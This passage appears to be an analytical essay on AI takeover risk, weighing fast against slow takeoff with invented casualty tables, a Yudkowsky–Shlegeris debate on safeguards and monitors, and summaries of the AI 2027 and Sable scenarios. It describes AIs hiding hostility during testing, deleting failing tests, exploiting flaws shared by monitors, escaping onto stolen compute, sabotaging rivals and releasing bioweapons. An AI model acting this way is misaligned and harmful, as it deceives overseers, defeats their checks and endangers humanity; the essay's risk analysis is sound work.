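Public estimates often combine the chance of an AI takeover with the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That figure allows for the possibility that no takeover happens, so it can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, which assumes a takeover. If a takeover were 40 per cent likely, Greenblatt's estimate would also imply a 10 per cent chance of extinction, though over a much longer period.

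Here are two invented cases, in which a slow takeoff halves the chance of a takeover but makes both success and failure deadlier.

| | Chance of takeover | Share killed if it succeeds | Share killed if it fails | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 60% | 40% | 2% | 25% |
| Slow takeoff | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |

In the fast case, nearly all the deaths follow a successful takeover. In the slow case, failed attempts account for 7 of the 25 points. On Greenblatt's figures for the other causes of death, a total death toll of 40 per cent would mean the takeover itself killed about 9 per cent of people, and a total of 60 per cent would mean it killed about 39 per cent.

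Small changes to these numbers decide which speed is safer:

| Change to the invented cases | Deaths in fast takeoff | Deaths in slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A slow takeoff has a 20% chance of takeover | 25% | 20% |
| A slow takeoff has a 40% chance of takeover | 25% | 30% |
| Failed attempts in a slow takeoff kill 20% | 25% | 32% |
| A successful takeover kills 90% at either speed | 55% | 34% |
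| A successful takeover kills 10% if fast and 30% if slow | 7% | 16% |

In the fourth row, an AI that wins kills nearly everyone, whatever happened during the contest. A slow takeoff would then leave more people alive on average than a fast one, even if it lowered the chance of a takeover only from 60 to 55 per cent. With the original numbers, it has to halve that chance just to leave as many alive. So people who expect a victorious AI to kill nearly everyone have the most to gain from extra time, provided it gives them any real chance of preventing a takeover. A long fight is more of a concern for those who expect the AI to spare almost everyone.

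The formula counts only deaths. In the original two cases, the same number of people die, but humanity is twice as likely to lose control of its future in the fast case. Extinction is also more likely in the fast case. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, the risk would be 15 per cent in the fast case and 7.5 per cent in the slow one. Even if a long contest raised that proportion to 40 per cent, the risk in the slow case would be 12 per cent.

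### Whether more time makes a takeover less likely

*The Problem* says that developers will have to solve many safety problems "on the first critical try, with little time to iterate". The discussion under it includes a long argument about what people could do with extra time. Critics replied that the claim relies on a very fast takeoff. One described a world in which AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and other remote work exist for several years before anything much stronger.

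In a slower takeoff, people would have more warning and more time for tests, and they could use human-level AIs for safety research or for jobs they would not trust to a superintelligence.

A defender of the statement asked whether three years with such AIs would really change its conclusion. A critic answered that the three years made the analysis much more complicated and made takeover look three times less likely. That reduction would lower the chance of takeover in the hypothetical fast case from 60 to 20 per cent. The slow takeoff would then cause fewer deaths, even though its contest is deadlier.

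Another commenter gave about a 60 per cent chance that AIs would not start scheming until some time after they had surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. People might then have time to hand safety research over to AIs that were not yet working against them. The commenter gave about a 35 per cent chance that all this would happen and the handover would succeed.

Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress solves the basic problem. He compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers' methods must work the first time the dragon is able to burn the city down, however much they learned when it was a baby and whether it matures in a day or a decade. He imagined two dozen things changing between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to do so. People notice early signs of twelve and find six more by looking, but the last six surprise them, and everyone dies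 if a third of their safeguards then fail.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that nobody could avoid all risk, but saw no reason to conclude that the safeguards would probably fail when conditions changed, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also argued that scheming and the ability to take over don't have to appear at the same level of capability. If scheming came much earlier than the ability to take over, researchers could study it while it was still fairly harmless. If it came much later, they would have help from very capable AIs that weren't yet trying to kill anyone. He didn't expect so many things to change at once in a gradual takeoff.

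Whether losing a third of the safeguards is fatal depends on how they fit together. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. People have about a 9 per cent chance of surviving if all six must work, but a 99.9 per cent chance if any one is enough. Another commenter made a similar point about monitors, that a single one catching an AI plotting could be enough to get it shut down. But an AI clever enough to take over might look for a flaw that all the monitors shared, and then having six would help little.

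Another objection is that tests may not reveal the hostility of an AI that is waiting for its chance. One commenter compared such an AI to a satellite that engineers can test only in "test mode" but that runs different software after launch. Shlegeris agreed that this was the frightening case, because people can't use what they observe to predict what an AI will do if it can hide its hostility. He aimed to make sure, before AIs reached that point, that they weren't hostile.

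Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagreed less about how companies would behave. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI models were already cheating by deleting tests that their code failed, and that nobody had stopped development to fix this. Shlegeris expected companies to be far less careful than his argument required. He argued only for what careful researchers could do with gradual progress, and did not predict that they would get the chance.

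An extra three years would therefore help a world that spent them on safety much more than one that spent them building stronger AI. The extra time seems likely to reduce the chance of a takeover somewhat, because people could learn at least something from weaker systems. However, the threefold figure is one commenter's judgement, and they did not explain how they calculated it. Lawfare's discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three open questions that affect the risk of extinction.

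### Warnings and failed attempts

A long contest gives weak AIs more time to make takeover attempts that fail. These attempts kill people, which raises $f$, but they could also frighten governments into action, which would lower $T$. Suppose a takeover is 50 per cent likely and would kill 60 per cent of the people alive at the time. A failed attack that killed 5 per cent of humanity would still reduce expected deaths if it brought the chance of a later takeover below about 44 per cent.

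It is uncertain whether a disaster would have that effect. In *Will there be warning shots?*, published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any visible disaster would probably come from a much weaker AI. People might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the world needed smarter AI to defend against pandemics. They also point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though researchers still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak.

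To learn from a failure, engineers also have to understand it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable cause and changed its spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. They may therefore learn little from a failed takeover except that their AI was dangerous.

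A slow takeoff could make warnings less effective, because each might be only slightly worse than the last. *The Lemoine Effect* describes how companies and governments get used to ignoring a mild form of a warning sign before the serious form arrives. A sudden jump in AI's abilities might alarm people more, though they would have less time to respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, if officials who already wanted one were ready to act. People may also become alarmed without a disaster. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, posted a warning that AI could end humanity. Fortune wrote that it might be the first such warning to reach a mainstream audience. Public attention does not stop an AI, but it can make governments respond faster to the next sign of danger.

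There can also be many failed attempts. Greenblatt notes that if many AIs go rogue, it is more likely that at least one will benefit from causing mass deaths, for instance by starting a pandemic. Protection against pandemics could save many lives in such attempts even if it did nothing to prevent an eventual takeover. This is another reason to keep $f$ and $T$ separate.

### Two published scenarios

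*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, includes a "race" ending in which everyone dies after a very short contest. In autumn 2027, researchers at an American company find signs that its best AI is working against them. A committee votes six to four to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI then secretly designs a successor to serve its own goals.

By December the successor could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could still "pull the plug", and it gains influence by giving excellent advice. December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. Over the next two years, AI transforms the economy and enters the armed forces, until everyone knows that people would lose a fight against it.

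The killing begins in mid-2030. By then robot factories have filled the land set aside for them and large parts of the ocean. For about three months the AI builds around the places where people live, then decides that people are too much of an impediment. It releases biological weapons in major cities, and most people die within hours. The contest ended about two and a half years earlier, and the AI kills mainly to clear space for its industry.

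In this ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs have different goals but make a deal at humanity's expense instead of fighting each other, so humans do not die from the cause Christiano considers most likely. The ending also illustrates how an AI's interest in humans could fail to save them. The AI stores scans of its victims' brains and breeds human-like creatures that excitedly approve of its work.

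The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book includes an earlier round of killing with a different motive. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer and runs secretly on stolen computing power. According to a study guide to the book, Sable is a formidable hacker and manipulator, but it doesn't understand itself well enough to become smarter without risking a change in its goals. About five months after it starts gathering resources, its main worry is that someone else will build a rival AI. It sabotages several companies but can't reach some military laboratories.

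Sable therefore releases a virus that gives people cancer. It still needs human workers to maintain its infrastructure, so it uses a disease that lets it choose whom to save. The disease kills 10 per cent of humanity within six months, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and robots begin to replace the dead workers. Three years after its escape, Sable understands its own workings and quickly becomes a superintelligence. It then kills the remaining people, either deliberately or as a side effect of its industry.

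| | When people die | How strong the AI is | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lose control | Overwhelmingly stronger than humanity | Clearing space for industry |
| Sable's virus | Within the first year or so after its escape, and again as the cancers return | Very capable, but dependent on people and afraid of rivals | Security |
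| Sable after becoming superintelligent | After about three years | Far beyond humanity | Industry, perhaps with deliberate killing |

Sable's virus is the clearest example in either scenario of a weak AI killing people for its own security. It also fits the earlier argument that an AI that depends on humans would have to spare useful workers. But the virus does not change how many people die in the end, because the superintelligence kills everyone who is left.

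Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow scenario among those they found plausible. If Sable had instead jumped straight from its first training run to superintelligence, there would have been no virus and no security motive, and humanity would have died up to three years sooner. They say in *Resources for Part II* that the details are not a prediction, though the ending is their best guess. So on their view, a longer contest changes when and why people die, but it saves lives only if people use the time to prevent superintelligence.

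In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the company responds to the same evidence of misalignment by slowing down, bringing in outside researchers and switching to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The developers catch the misalignment and eventually build a superintelligence that does what they want. The extra caution helps by preventing a takeover, not by making one less deadly. Because this is a scenario, it can't show how likely that outcome is.

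Both stories also assume that people are badly defended against disease. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that a world with such powerful AI would have far better defences than today's, and that a biological attack is much less certain to succeed than the scenario suggests. A longer contest would leave more time to build those defences. But they would protect people only if they worked without the AI's cooperation. In the race ending, the AI advises governments and helps run the armed forces, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the doctors treating the cancers are copies of Sable.
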